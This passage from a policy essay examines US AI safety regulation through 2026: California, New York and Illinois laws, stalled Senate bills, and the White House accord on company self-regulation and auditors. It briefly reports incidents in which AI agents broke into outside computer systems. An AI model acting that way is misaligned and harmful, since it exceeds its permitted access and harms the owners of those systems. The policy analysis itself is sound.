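After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended more transparency, and Wiener used it in rewriting SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

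| Practice | What companies had promised | What state law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul, 2024) | Publish one (California, New York) and comply with it (California) |
| Reports on new models | Describe capabilities and limits (White House, 2023) | Publish a report with each new frontier model (California) |
| Protecting model weights | Invest in security (White House, 2023) | Describe the measures in the framework (California) |
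| Safety incidents | Share information about risks with governments (White House, 2023) | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
| Independent audits | No promise of regular audits, only outside help with testing (White House, 2023) | Once a year from 2028 (Illinois) |
| Stopping if the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model (Seoul, 2024) | No such duty in California, and New York removed one from its bill |

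California's requirements follow company practice closely. The law also requires companies to describe how they protect their model weights, the area where they had scored worst. Unlike a promise, it applies to every developer above the threshold, including those that never signed anything, and a developer that makes a false statement about its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the framework duty and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

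Companies can still weaken their frameworks under California's SB 53. A developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

These laws leave out the Seoul promise that would cost companies the most, which was not to release a model whose risks were too high. SB 1047 contained a legal version of it, as did the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including removing the ban on releasing such models. Voluntary frameworks may have made it seem natural for lawmakers to require only disclosure. The simpler explanation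 is that companies lobbied hardest against the rules that would have cost them most, as they would have done without the Seoul summit.

Still, these states' laws are hard to reconcile with the idea that promises satisfy legislators. New York set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and Illinois added a requirement for audits, which few companies had offered. Promises usually came before laws, but Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026, two months before the companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire auditors voluntarily.

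### What state committees wrote about AI's risks

State officials could also have lost sight of AI's larger risks without citing any company's promise. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined how American state policymakers describe AI. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study it and that 18 of these had published reports. They coded the benefits and risks in all 18, then compared the risks with an established catalogue drawn from academic research.

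The reports emphasized benefits more than risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. Academic researchers stress that harm comes from the way a technology combines with the institutions and people around it, whereas the committees "emphasize isolated risks". In a hypothetical case, a committee might treat a biased hiring program as faulty software and ignore why employers want to screen applicants so cheaply.

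Treating harms separately resembles the narrow diagnosis that worries Chater and Loewenstein, but it doesn't mean blaming individuals for them, and a state can pass a law against each one. States have done a good deal of this. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they have concentrated on targeted subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though states already keen to regulate may have been the ones that set up committees.

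The study did not examine whether companies' promises had influenced the committees. The researchers work mostly on how people interact with computers, and they acknowledge that their own field's list of risks is not an ideal standard either.

### Congress before the accord

Pressure for a federal law peaked in September 2026, after companies disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Some executives also wanted rules, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

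Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating another with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

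These talks ran into trouble well before the White House produced an accord. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators differed over how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. Early on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could not take it up until after the November election.

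### 29 September 2026

Later that day, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of leading technology companies, members of his cabinet and Speaker Johnson. Meanwhile, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A bill can pass quickly this way, but one objection is enough to stop it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), and Cruz objected.

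After the exchange in the Senate, the White House published its agreement with the companies, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

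| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Six companies that chose to sign | Developers of frontier models |
| Who sets the standards | Each company, for its own technology | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Checks before release | Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour | The board gets access at least 45 days before release |
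| Outside review | Evaluators from outside the company, and an independent committee of its board of directors | The AI Safety Board |
| Enforcement | None announced | The board's standards would be enforceable |

The bill would also have made developers report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the one-page accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". After listing specific steps, the accord adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When reporters asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding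 people."

Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to be treating the accord as "mission accomplished". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agreed that the companies would do more later, though that could mean either further promises or a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Duball described it as a stopgap until there is federal legislation.

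Cruz gave different reasons for blocking Warner's bill. He thought it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and presented AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Congress, he said, should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". In Roll Call's account, he did not argue that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary. He said that he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill.

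Speaker Johnson's response was much closer to crowding out. After the White House lunch, he resisted calls for regulation and committed only to further deliberation. Roll Call's reporters noted that he did not describe what a future law might contain and instead promoted the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review. Johnson, who decides which bills the House votes on, was pointing to a voluntary promise when people asked him for a law. But he also gave reporters another explanation, that agreement on AI was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report obsolete.

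Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, saw the meeting as preparation for rules, a way of "getting the process started". He suggested finding out which self-imposed rules the industry could work with, perhaps leading to a form of certification, and letting state legislatures learn from the result. By contrast, Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who sponsored the bill with Warner, doubted that the companies would choose to restrain themselves. They were preparing to go public and could maximise the value of the share sale instead.

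### Would the bill have passed without the accord?

The companies' accord almost certainly did not delay legislation in September. A single senator could stop the bill, and Ted Cruz would have objected to its contents even if no companies had visited the White House. The next day he blocked another bill, which would have let people sue over AI-generated imitations of them, even though its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, was a fellow Republican. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) presents this as part of a long disagreement between the two over how to regulate AI. An accord about testing and auditing frontier models probably doesn't explain that objection, so Cruz was evidently ready to block AI bills for other reasons.

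Cruz's consent would also have been only the first step. Suppose, generously, that there was a 10% chance that no senator would object, a 20% chance that the House would then pass the bill, and a 25% chance that Trump would sign it. The bill's chance of becoming law would have been 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5%. These figures are invented, but Johnson had not committed to any legislation and Trump opposed it. On these figures, the accord reduced the bill's chances by at most half a percentage point, because it couldn't reduce them below zero.

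The administration's preferences explain much of what happened. Vice President J.D. Vance praised its choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A government that has already ruled out regulation needs something else to offer when the public is alarmed. As in Lyon's model, political opposition then explains both the weak programme and the absence of a law. By contrast, the German government had threatened a law before it accepted industry's climate declaration.

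The accord could have more effect on what Congress did later. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Schatz wanted senators to take up AI in the "lame-duck" session, after the election and before the new Congress arrived in January, and Cruz had mentioned the same period for his own bill. The companies' promises gave leaders who disliked regulation a better excuse to let that session pass without acting.

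The companies also had more reason to make voluntary commitments as the election approached. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, despite their welcome at the White House. Reuters reported in November that the Democrats had won the midterms. If a company thought a law had a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2027, an accord that reduced this to 25% could benefit it far more than one that defeated Warner's request in September. We do not know whether the companies reasoned this way. Several of their leaders had asked for regulation only weeks earlier, though asking carries little risk when neither the president nor the Speaker is likely to agree.

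In the Stanford experiments, full participation did most to weaken support for regulation, and this accord lacked it too. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments but were not among the accord's six signatories, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. No Chinese developers took part. Warner's supporters could therefore argue that a law would reach companies that the accord did not, and the polls in the following weeks found no drop in public support for stricter rules.

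The accord could displace state laws more directly. Cruz and the Trump administration have long wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Migineishvili and colleagues note that the administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected in 2025. A federal law could now turn the accord's four steps into legal duties and also override the states. If the federal duties were weak, the law would replace compulsory audits in Illinois and enforceable frameworks in California with rules closer to what the companies had written themselves. But the draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September combined an override with a duty of care and a power to block models, which is more than any of the three states requires. The accord makes a weak federal law easier to write, but it doesn't make either version inevitable.

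### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force met the companies' leaders and agreed deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI.

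| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls, and begin reviews by their boards of directors |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the companies still face no penalty for missing them. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who could lose the work if they are too critical. An audit under the Illinois law has the same weakness if the developer picks the auditor, but the developer can't cancel the requirement.

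If the companies meet the deadlines, legislators will learn what an audit of a frontier model costs, what access an auditor needs and what the minimum standards look like in writing, which they could not learn from the 2023 promises. Going by Denicolò's model, such evidence can make a law more likely by showing that the rule is affordable. It could also make a law seem unnecessary to someone already reluctant, as Johnson was. By early December neither Warner's bill nor the one Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating had become law.

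Meanwhile, companies continued to sign new pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the developers that had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the text. The ten principles concern a "human-centred approach" to AI and are broader than the White House accord, which at least gives outsiders a date on which they can ask each company to name its auditor.
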